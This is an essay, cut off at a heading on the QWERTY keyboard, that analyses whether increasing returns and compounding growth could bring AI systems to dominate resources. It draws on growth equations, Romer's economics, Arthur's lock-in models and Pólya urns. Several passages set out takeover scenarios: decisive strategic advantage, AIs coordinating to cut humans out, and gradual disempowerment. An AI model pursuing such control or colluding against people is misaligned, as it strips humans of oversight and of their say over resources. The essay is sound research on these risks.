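# Increasing returns and compounding capability as a route to AI dominance

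## What it means for power to compound toward AI systems

A quantity compounds when each round of growth adds to the base for the next, as interest does in a savings account. Several features of artificial intelligence (AI) could make the power of AI systems grow in this way. Businesses that run AI earn income and spend part of it on more AI. AI systems write code and run experiments that lead to better AI systems. A leading developer may find it easier to keep its lead. Some researchers argue that these feedback loops would eventually take AI systems from a minor role in the world's affairs to a dominant one. Others expect the loops to weaken, or expect people to keep control of the gains. The question is at least as much about the economics of growth and competition as about computer science.

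### Power, levels and shares

Power here means the ability to decide how resources are used and to prevail when someone disputes the decision. A trading program may choose thousands of trades an hour, but the firm that runs it holds the power if it can easily switch the program off. If switching it off would bankrupt the firm within a week, it is less clear who holds the power, and much of the disagreement about AI concerns cases like this. AI dominance is the state in which AI systems, rather than the people who own or direct them, decide how most resources are used.

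A party's level is how much it has, and its share is its fraction of the total. A pensioner whose income rises by a tenth while everyone else's doubles has a higher level but a smaller share. Dominance depends on share, so AI systems could come to dominate even as every human grew richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth in absolute terms but lose their influence over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute, because AI systems with most of the purchasing power might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

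The philosopher Adam Bales draws a related distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* between power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, and power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and other people, now healthier, can do more too. So the argument that humans must lose power because AI systems will gain it fails, since it switches between the two meanings. A larger share for AI systems does mean a smaller share for humans, because shares always add up to one, but how much that loss would harm people is a separate question. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Human life might go well there, but humans would have almost no say in the direction of civilisation.

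### Feedback and the growth law

In positive feedback, a process's output today raises its output tomorrow. A familiar example is the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Some positive feedback loops fade and others keep growing, depending on how strongly each step responds to the one before.

Economists measure that response with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more water gives a garden 0.5% more tomatoes, the elasticity is 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that helps to improve AI. It multiplies the elasticities around a loop to get the loop's strength. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, progress speeds up even with no increase in outside inputs such as human labour.

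Elasticities can change along the way, usually because inputs depend on each other. Complements must be used together, like left and right shoes, so the scarcer one limits output. Substitutes can replace each other. If AI systems can substitute for human researchers at every step of research, a shortage of researchers no longer limits progress. But if one step still needs a person, that person's working hours become a bottleneck, because they grow slowly and hold back the whole process.

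A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the level of something, such as money or computing power, dx/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p is itself an elasticity: it gives the percentage by which growth speeds up when x is 1% larger. Below 1, x keeps growing, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. At exactly 1, the percentage stays constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1, the percentage itself rises as x rises. The contrast shows up in how long each successive doubling takes, if the first takes two years:

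| Growth exponent p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

In the bottom row, the doublings speed up so quickly that infinitely many fit into four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation fits until growth hits some limit, just as exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

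Ordinary investment is close to the exponential row, since large and small fortunes can earn roughly the same percentage return. In *Superintelligence 7*, a thread for an online reading group, KatjaGrace (2014) asked why we should expect an explosion from intelligence when money that earns more money grows steadily. One reader answered that using intelligence to redesign the mind that does the investing is an entirely new kind of investment. That may be right, but it does not give a value for p.

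Unlike money, capability also has no agreed unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ord points out that the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI capability grows exponentially, or faster, therefore means little without saying how capability is being measured.

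### Three meanings of "increasing returns"

Writers on AI often say it has increasing returns. The phrase has three meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Production has increasing returns to scale when a proportional rise in all inputs yields a more than proportional rise in output. For example, a bakery has increasing returns if it doubles its ovens, flour and staff and bakes two and a half times as much bread because each baker can now specialise. AI has a source of such returns in the ease of copying trained systems. Kulveit and colleagues observe that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly, whereas a trained AI system can be duplicated for the price of the computing power to run it. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over any number of copies.

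A product has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to its first user but becomes nearly indispensable once all their friends have joined. These returns can entrench a product even if it is no better than its rivals.

An accumulated stock has increasing returns when having more of it makes it easier to add to. Someone who already knows three thousand words of a language, for example, picks up new ones faster than a beginner does. In the growth law, this is the case where p is above 1, so doubling the stock more than doubles the speed at which it grows. An AI company could have increasing returns in production and adoption but diminishing returns in research if it had large savings from copying its systems and many loyal users, while each new improvement in its algorithms took more work than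 the last.

### How the idea developed

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reject the word "unquestionably". Even if each machine can design a better one, the process can slow down if improvements get harder to find or some necessary input stays scarce.

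In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether such growth would be local, with one system outrunning all others, or spread across the whole economy. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another in private until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The laboratory lost most of its funding within a few years and displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which no single team can supply. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was a poor guide to AI because human inventors improve their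 tools but not their own brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the inventor as well.

They also disagreed about how spread-out growth would affect people. Hanson, on Yudkowsky's account, expected existing law to protect humans even if AIs did most of the economy's work, because AIs that broke it would risk their own legal protection. Yudkowsky expected the AIs to coordinate and cut humans out. Competition among many AI systems would prevent any one of them from ruling, but it would not guarantee that humans stay in control.

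The best-known account of the local version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage, a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). The 2023 paper uses a narrower test, under which the leader must have an effective counter to every move its opponents could make. The technology needed also depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. AI dominance is broader than Bostrom's concept of one agent that nobody can stop, because thousands of AI systems with no common plan could together decide how most resources are used.

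Kulveit and colleagues took up that second possibility in 2025. In their scenario, firms, governments and cultural institutions replace people with cheaper and better AI, and people gradually lose influence because those institutions no longer depend on their participation. This requires no sudden jump in capability or coordinated grab for power. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Economists have begun to estimate whether the resulting feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

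### Growth of AI, wealth of owners, power of AI systems

Writers on this subject often treat three claims as one, though each can be true without the others: that AI is growing fast, that the people who own it are growing rich, and that AI systems themselves are coming to hold power.

If AI improved very quickly but competition between developers pushed prices down, customers would get most of the gain and owners would earn ordinary profits. Owners could also become enormously rich while keeping full control of their systems, which would concentrate power among a few people. AI systems could also come to hold power without rapid growth if people delegated one decision after another to them, as in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. For similar reasons, Chan and colleagues distinguish the risk that humans lose control of AI systems from the risk that a state or company uses AI to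 escape the usual checks on its power.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A chart of rising AI capability or of a developer's rising revenue is relevant to the first two claims, but it provides very little evidence about whether the humans who receive the revenue still decide how to spend it.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that compounding leads to AI dominance depends on six premises. Any of them could be false, and the following sections test each in turn.

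1. AI capability yields resources. Better AI has to bring in money, computing power or some other means of action for whoever deploys it.

2. Resources and capability yield more capability. Bales describes two such loops. In the economic one, profit pays for research, which produces more profitable systems. In the technical one, AI tools help to build better AI tools.

3. Returns do not fall enough to stop this. *Superintelligence* relies heavily on this premise: *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that restates the book's argument as numbered propositions, includes one to the effect that machine intelligence puts up little resistance to improvement.

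4. Humans without comparable AI cannot keep up. This is the step from a rising level to a rising share. Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position was that a faster grower eventually wins whatever its starting handicap. Hanson's own list of equalising forces includes leaked information, shared technical standards and antitrust law.

5. The gains come under the control of AI systems. Bales's route to this outcome needs AI systems with goals of their own, and the most radical versions need goals of nearly unlimited scope. Kulveit and colleagues need much less: it is enough that organisations which hand decisions to AI outcompete organisations which do not.

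6. No limit or counterforce acts before dominance. Physical ceilings could act, and so could governments. In the reading-group thread that KatjaGrace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking the world's resources unpunished.

An argument that depends on six premises is fragile. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all six together about 26%. But the premises are less demanding than they may look. Steady growth is enough to shift shares under premise 3 if everything else grows more slowly, so the premise does not require an intelligence explosion. The failure of one premise also would not restore the present balance of power. If premise 5 failed and the others held, a small group of people might own nearly everything. If premise 6 failed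 late, growth would stop with AI systems already in control of a large minority of the world's resources, and humans would have to live with that division.

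## Where increasing returns come from and what they do to shares

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

If a company builds a second factory identical to its first and hires equally good staff, it should make twice as much. Economists call this the replication argument, the usual reason for assuming constant returns to scale. Output can more than double only if both factories can use some input that the company doesn't have to duplicate.

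Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, identified that input as ideas, meaning designs or instructions for turning raw materials into something useful. Ideas are nonrival because many firms can use the same design at once, whereas machines, workers and fuel are rival because one firm's use of them keeps others from using them.

Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory with 100 workers to make it. A second factory and 100 more workers double the output, and nobody has to redesign the drive. Suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. Doubling everything, design work included, then triples the storage the firm produces, since it makes twice as many drives and each holds half as much again. If A stands for ideas, X for all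 the rival inputs and F for the output they yield, the argument is:

F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X)

Jones (2019) describes this in *Paul Romer* as constant returns to objects and increasing returns to objects and ideas together. The increasing returns require only that better ideas have some value. In the disk-drive example, doubling the engineering time improves the drive by only 50%, so research has diminishing returns even though production as a whole has increasing returns.

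Firms also need some market power to recover the cost of developing nonrival ideas. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales would cover the factory and wages but not the design. Firms will therefore pay for design work only if they can at least partly stop others from using the result and can charge more than the cost of production. This market power need not make them rich. In Romer's model, new firms can enter freely, so over time the extra margin only just repays the cost of the designs.

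An idea that everyone is free to use makes people better off without favouring anyone. Jones mentions oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Any number of parents can use the recipe at once. To gain a larger share from an idea, its holder needs a patent, secrecy or some other way to stop others from using it.

### Training once and running many copies

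Romer contrasted a design, which is nonrival, with a person's ability to add, which is rival because it is tied to one body. The skills of a trained AI model are nonrival, like a design, because the model can be copied easily. Only the chips that run the copies are rival.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to work out how large the resulting returns in production are. Let T be the compute spent on training a model and I the compute spent on running it, which the industry calls inference. Epoch AI assumes that doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. It also assumes that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. They can train a model for longer so that it needs less compute to do a given job, for example, or train it less and let it reason for longer. If ten times more training makes up for a 10^c-fold cut in inference, the two assumptions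 together imply:

output = constant × I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At c = 1, a developer that doubled its chips and used them for both purposes would get four times the output.

This can't go on forever, because the trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude and every task needs some minimum of computation however good the model is. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns from this source for only some number of doublings. The formula also leaves out prices. A large increase in AI output would lower the price of each unit, so revenue would rise by less than output.

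The fixed cost is larger than the cost of training one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that developers also pay for experiments, artificially generated training data and models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running its models, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Two Chinese developers with far lower sales spent more on research compute relative to running their models. The ratio was nearly four to one at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about twenty to one at Z.ai in the first half of the year. This is what one would expect if a large customer base helps to spread a fixed cost, although three companies are a small sample and the Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections.

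The leaders also have to keep spending. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers, but a developer can't keep relying on income from a model it has already trained while its rivals train better ones.

Running the copies is also expensive, and having more customers does not lower the cost per customer. Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods work largely by getting models to produce longer chains of reasoning, which would make high running costs a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can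 first do it might cost $500 two years later. The estimate relies on benchmarks, where small, cheap models tend to look better than they do in practice. But if it is even roughly right, the number of copies is limited mostly by the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time.

### Coordination and the size of organisations

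Companies stop growing at some point, even in industries where a bigger company could produce more cheaply. One reason is that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Staff have interests of their own, managers spend time checking on them, and departments keep information from each other.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would remove most of these costs. If every worker in a company were a copy of one AI system that faithfully served the chief executive, the copies could get honest information from each other, and the company would not need to audit them. Monopolies in different industries could merge and supply each other at cost instead of each adding a markup. Such a company could grow far beyond the size at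 which human companies stop growing. The paper extends the argument to countries: some might put their whole economy under a single AGI and outcompete those that refused. Bostrom had already written in *Superintelligence* that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Dai's main critic in the discussion below the post, doubted that disloyalty was the main problem. In Shah's experience of large companies, people were willing to follow the plan, but it was too big and complicated for any of them to understand. Loyal copies would still have to share what they knew. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and step in only where joint action was worthwhile. Shah worried that divisions sheltered from outside competition would become inefficient, and Dai answered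 that the company could keep separate accounts and close those that lost money. By the end, Shah accepted that conflicts of interest were probably the bigger problem. Dai also remained somewhat unsure, because Robin Hanson had remarked that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

The argument is weaker if the economy runs on many specialised AI services instead of copies of one general system, since services built for different purposes could have conflicting aims. Unlike human staff, a company's copies would also share the same blind spots and might all fail at once, and the company would lose the variety that produces new ideas.

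Law and politics could stop the growth as well. Shah expected antitrust law to go on preventing companies from becoming too powerful, and thought the greater danger was a government that no longer needed its people's consent. Shah also questioned whether countries really compete on efficiency, since inefficient ones rarely disappear. Dai answered that a less efficient country would survive but control less and less of the world's resources, and have correspondingly little say in the future. Dai also cautioned that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to beat markets, likewise on theoretical grounds.

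Easier coordination changes shares only if some organisations have it and others do not. If every country and company had equally good AI, all of them could grow without any one increasing its share. In the case Dai describes, the copies obey a person, so the power goes to that person rather than to the AI systems.

### From returns in production to a growth law

Growth speeds up only when output produces more of the inputs and those inputs, taken together, have increasing returns. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain why world economic growth accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the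 older figures are rough estimates.

Around 1880 richer families in the leading economies began having fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people and the loop broke. Income per person at the economic frontier has grown about 2% a year since. AI that could replace workers in both production and research would restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems, much as it once used food to support more people. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

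Epoch AI gives a stripped-down version in which AI systems make computer chips. A fixed fraction of the chips trains models, the rest run them, and all output goes into more chips, which never wear out. If K is the number of chips and T the training compute accumulated so far, then:

dK/dt is proportional to K·T^c, and dT/dt is proportional to K

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that K ends up proportional to T^(1+c). With c = 1, T is proportional to the square root of K, and the number of chips follows the growth law dx/dt = k·x^p with p = 1.5. When further training no longer improves the models, dK/dt is proportional to K alone, and p falls to 1 in the same economy.

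### Two rivals under the same growth law

Dividing both sides of the growth law by x gives the percentage rate at which a party grows:

growth rate = k·x^(p−1)

The constant k measures how efficiently a party turns what it has into more. At p = 1, the size x drops out of the formula, so only efficiency matters.

Suppose that AI-run firms hold 1% of an economy's capital and grow by 8% a year, while all other firms grow by 3%, with continuous compounding in both cases. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 99 and grows at the difference between their rates:

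ratio after t years = (1/99)·e^(0.05t)

The AI-run firms reach half of the total when the ratio reaches 1. With a gap of 5 percentage points, this takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 years. With a gap of 20 points, it takes 23 years. At the 5-point gap, the AI-run firms still hold only about 9% after 46 years, half the time to parity. They hold 99% about 92 years after parity.

At parity, the other firms own almost sixteen times as much capital as they did at the start. Their capital has grown every year, but their share has fallen from 99% to 50%. A persistent gap in growth rates is enough to cause this without increasing returns, whether the gap comes from better technology or from saving more of each year's income.

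The two best-known AI developers show how large such gaps can be. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. The periods differ, but if one company's revenue grows ninefold in a year and another's grows threefold, the ratio of the first to the second triples. The smaller company grew faster, so size alone can't have determined growth over that period. The calculation above also holds each growth rate constant, whereas Anthropic's increased, and nobody should expect rates like these to last for decades.

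Now let p be 2, and let two rivals with the same k start with 60 and 40 units. The growth law then has an exact solution:

x(t) = x0/(1 − k·x0·t)

where x0 is the starting level. If the leader grows at first by 10% a year, k·x0 is 0.1 for the leader and about 0.067 for the rival. After five years the leader has 120 units and the rival 60, so the leader's share has risen from 60% to 67%. After nine years they have 600 and 100. At that point the leader is growing at a rate of 100% a year and the rival at about 17%, though neither has become any more efficient. The formula sends the leader to infinity at year ten, so something has to break before then, but by that time most of the change in shares has already happened.

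At p = 1/2 the same two rivals drift towards equality. The solution is now x(t) = (√x0 + k·t/2)², and as time passes the growing term k·t/2, which is the same for both, swamps the difference in starting points. With the same 10% initial growth for the leader, the shares compare as follows:

| Leader's share after | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 years | 58% | 60% | 67% |
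| 9 years | 57% | 60% | 86% |
| 9.9 years | 57% | 60% | 98% |

In the p = 0.5 column, the leader still has 53% after fifty years, and its absolute lead has grown from 20 units to about 75. The shares approach equality only because the two parties are equally efficient. If one party's k were twice the other's, the ratio between them would settle at 2 squared, or 4 to 1, whatever they started with.

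### Why p = 1 is the dividing line

Size speeds up growth when p is above 1, slows it when p is below 1, and has no effect when p is exactly 1, so at p = 1 a small party with any advantage in efficiency will eventually overtake a large one. AI systems that start with 1% of the total would need to be more than 99 times as efficient as their rival to win at p = 2, about ten times as efficient at p = 1.5, and about 1.6 times at p = 1.1. Increasing returns to an accumulated stock therefore protect whoever is already large, which today means humans and their institutions. They help AI systems towards dominance only if those systems have become the larger party or start ahead in the relevant stock.

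The line between coexistence and dominance is less sharp in practice than on paper. At p = 0.9 two rivals coexist, but if one is twice as efficient as the other, the ratio settles at 2 to the tenth power, about 1,000 to 1, which would look like dominance to the smaller party. Over a wide range of sizes, even small departures of p from 1 have large effects. In *The monetary growth order* (2012), the chemist von Kiedrowski and the biologist Szathmáry proposed that central banks reduce inequality by making savings compound with an exponent slightly below 1. At p = 1 and 5% interest, any sum grows 148-fold in a century. At p = 0.95, by their calculation, one euro grows 87-fold and a billion euros only 5.5-fold.

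Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge, because a real process is unlikely to have an exponent of exactly 1. Ord observes that this argument assumes a power law. If growth is proportional to x·log(x), x grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in finite time. Two equally efficient rivals under that law still move apart, since the logarithm of the ratio between them grows exponentially, and the leader's share approaches 100%. A share can therefore run away without the mathematical explosion at p = 2, as long as the larger party keeps growing by the larger percentage.

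### The same laws among replicating molecules

Researchers studying the origin of life had worked out these consequences by the early 1990s. In 1986 von Kiedrowski observed a short strand of genetic material that helped to assemble copies of itself from smaller pieces. Finished strands tend to stick together in pairs, and a paired strand can't serve as a template. The more strands there are, the larger the fraction stuck in pairs, so their number grows more slowly than exponentially, at a rate roughly proportional to its square root (the case p = 1/2). In 1989 Szathmáry and Gladkih realised that under this kind of growth, Darwin's survival of the fittest gives way to "survival of everybody", a phrase that Meszéna and Szathmáry trace to a 1991 paper by Szathmáry.

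Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, derive the outcome for each exponent by imagining a reactor with a steady inflow of raw material and an outflow that keeps the total number of molecules constant. Because the total is fixed, the equations describe shares directly. Two rivals growing without limit pass through the same sequence of shares, but at a different speed.

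When p is below 1, a rare type of molecule can always gain on a common one, so all types coexist. When p equals 1, the most efficient type displaces the others, even if it starts out rare. When p is above 1, whichever type is common enough at the start keeps out newcomers, including more efficient ones. Kamimura and Kaneko call this survival of the first. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry mention the genetic code as a possible case, in which one version may have spread early and permanently shut out every alternative.

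The simple equation misleads for real molecules when a type is rare. For p below 1, the growth rate k·x^(p−1) rises without limit as x approaches zero, so a type close to extinction always recovers. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, call this an artefact. They modelled the pairing of strands explicitly and found that rare types grow at a high but finite rate, which is not always enough to save them, so only a limited number of types can coexist.

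When they also added one exponential replicator to a community of slower-growing kinds, it absorbed every increase in the total, while the others stayed at the same concentration. This could happen even if the newcomer copied itself more slowly than the others did, and chance fluctuations could then drive them extinct. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) had found nearly the opposite using the simpler power law. In that model, a replicator with p below 1 can drive out an exponential one, but never the reverse. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a party behaves when it is small, which a single exponent describes badly.

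Human-run firms that need scarce skilled staff to grow and AI-run firms that need only money for more chips might be a mixed pair of this kind. The human-run firms could stay the same size and still lose most of their share. We can use the chemistry to work out what would follow if firms grew this way, but not to establish whether they do.

The growth exponent can also change with conditions. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two types of molecule that each help the other to replicate, which in theory gives p = 2. When replication was slow, the molecules did grow with p = 2. When the same reaction ran fast, they packed into a dense cluster where only those at the edge had room to replicate, and p dropped to about 1/2 on a flat surface and 2/3 in three dimensions.

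### What the two-rival model leaves out

The rivals in these calculations never affect each other. They do not trade or copy each other, although trade could let the slower party share in the faster one's growth, and copying would bring their values of k closer together. The model also leaves out chance, so two equal rivals with the same k stay equal forever, which real competitors rarely do. Finally, it combines everything a party has into one quantity, x, even though a firm can have plenty of money but few chips, or own powerful AI systems that make no decisions.

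The rivals also do not fight. A majority that sees its share slipping might use force while it still can, and in the 92-year example it would have most of a century to notice. A small party with a large lead in weapons might attack rather than wait for slow growth to raise its share. Lastly, the rivals' growth has no shared limit, whereas real rivals may need the same land, energy or chips, so that one can grow only by leaving less for the other.

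## How early leads become locked in

The growth law leaves out chance, which can put one of two equal rivals slightly ahead, perhaps through a well-timed order or a temporary setback for the other. Such accidents often cancel out over time, but Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out when they decide the outcome. When they do, the result is called lock-in, a state in which one option's accumulated advantage is so large that ordinary incentives no longer get people to switch.

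### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In the 1890s, car buyers could choose between steam, electric and petrol engines, and nobody knew which would win. Arthur reduced this kind of contest to two technologies, A and B. Each adopter keeps an old machine until it wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and stick with it. Half the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. The machines wear out at unpredictable times, so to an observer, R and S adopters arrive in random order.

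Both technologies have increasing returns to adoption, because engineers learn from each machine in use and improve the next one. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version, in which nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1·nA | 8 + 0.1·nB |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1·nA | 10 + 0.1·nB |

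The first few adopters follow their natural preferences. But an S adopter does at least as well with A as soon as

8 + 0.1·nA ≥ 10 + 0.1·nB, which means nA − nB ≥ 20

The lead of 20 comes from dividing the S adopter's natural preference for B, 2 points, by the 0.1 points that each earlier adopter adds. When A leads by exactly 20, the S adopter's payoffs are equal, and we can assume people then join the majority. By the same reasoning, R adopters choose B once it is 20 ahead.

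Until either happens, A's lead rises by one with each R adopter and falls by one with each S adopter. This is a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one pound at a time on a fair coin. Once either technology leads by 20, both types choose it and its lead can only grow. These two limits are called absorbing barriers. A random walk between them is certain to reach one eventually, so one technology always takes the market.

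Lock-in takes 400 adoptions on average. If the lead is d, the next adopter changes it to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, and the average of the two squares is d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by 1 per adoption on average, and at the barrier it equals 20², or 400. About half of all such markets lock in within 300 adoptions, but about 6% are still undecided after 1,000.

If A wins after exactly 400 adoptions, it has 210 adopters and B has 190. A's share is only 52.5%, so the contest still looks close even though it is over. After 4,000 adoptions, A's share is 95%.

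Luck decides the outcome only when the two sides are closely matched to begin with. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the contest as gambler's ruin, a probability problem with a standard formula for the odds. By that formula, technology A wins half the time when half of adopters prefer it, 69% of the time when 51% do, and 98% of the time when 55% do.

With diminishing returns, the barriers instead reflect the walk back towards the middle. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because the best dam sites go first, so it gets more expensive as people build more of it. If each adoption lowered a technology's payoff by 0.1 instead of raising it, R adopters would switch to B when A got 20 ahead, and the lead would shrink again. A lead of 20 out of 10,000 adoptions gives A a share of 50.1%, so the market ends up almost evenly split. Both technologies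 can also survive under increasing returns if the gains from use run out early. If experience could never add more than 1 point to A's payoff, it could not overcome an S adopter's 2-point preference for B.

### What follows from lock-in

One of Arthur's four conclusions is that the market may settle on the worse technology even when everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose that all adopters are alike, and that technology A gives each new adopter a benefit of 10 + 0.1·nA while B gives 4 + 0.3·nB, where nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The first adopter chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. Everyone else does the same, because B never gets the use it would need to improve. The 101st adopter receives 20 from A, but would have received 34 from B if the first hundred people had chosen B.

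The outcome is also inflexible, because the subsidy needed to change it grows with the lead. In the earlier example with two types of adopter, when A is 30 ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 point is enough to bring an S adopter back to B. When A is 420 ahead, the subsidy must be just over 40 points. This makes it hard for a government to keep both technologies in use, since a small subsidy changes nothing and a large one may tip the whole market the other way. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should back it at the outset, when a little support can still work.

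Someone who knew every payoff could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. The early accidents never average out, so A may have won because several R adopters happened to need new machines in the same month. Historians can therefore be wrong to assume that the winner must have been better.

Arthur acknowledged the model's simplifications. In the model, nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to win early customers or plan a strategy against the other side. Adopters can't wait to see what happens. Their payoffs depend only on past choices, so they have no reason to think about future ones. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that forward-looking adopters can make lock-in worse. If people expect A to win, they have a reason to choose it before it is far ahead.

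### Chance and the growth exponent

A simpler model drops the preferences and connects lock-in to the growth exponent p. Balls arrive one at a time and fall into one of two bins, and the chance that a bin gets the next ball is proportional to the number of balls it already holds, raised to the power p. The mathematicians Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the case p = 1 in 1923, and mathematicians call the whole family Pólya urns. If the bins hold 60 and 40 balls, the results are:

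| Exponent p | Chance that the larger bin gets the next ball | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | One bin gets every new ball |
| 1 | 60% | Shares settle at a level that depends on luck |
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares |

The larger bin's share tends to rise when its chance of getting the next ball is higher than its present share. At p = 2, a bin with 60% of the balls has a 69% chance of getting the next one, so its lead tends to widen. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) describes how, for any p above 1, one bin receives every ball after some finite time. If the bins already hold many balls, the one with the majority is very likely to stay ahead.

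At p = 1 there is no barrier and no monopoly, but early luck still permanently affects the final shares. If each bin starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely, from nearly all the balls in one bin to nearly all in the other. If each starts with 50, the final shares are usually within about five percentage points of half. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) notes that when p is below 1, the final shares don't depend on the starting numbers.

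*A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) observes that monopolies in real markets are usually weaker than those in the model, and that several very large parties often coexist. The change from sharing to monopoly may also be gradual. In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) found that when feedback is close to p = 1, the shares can form a hierarchy that is neither an even split nor a full monopoly.

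### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

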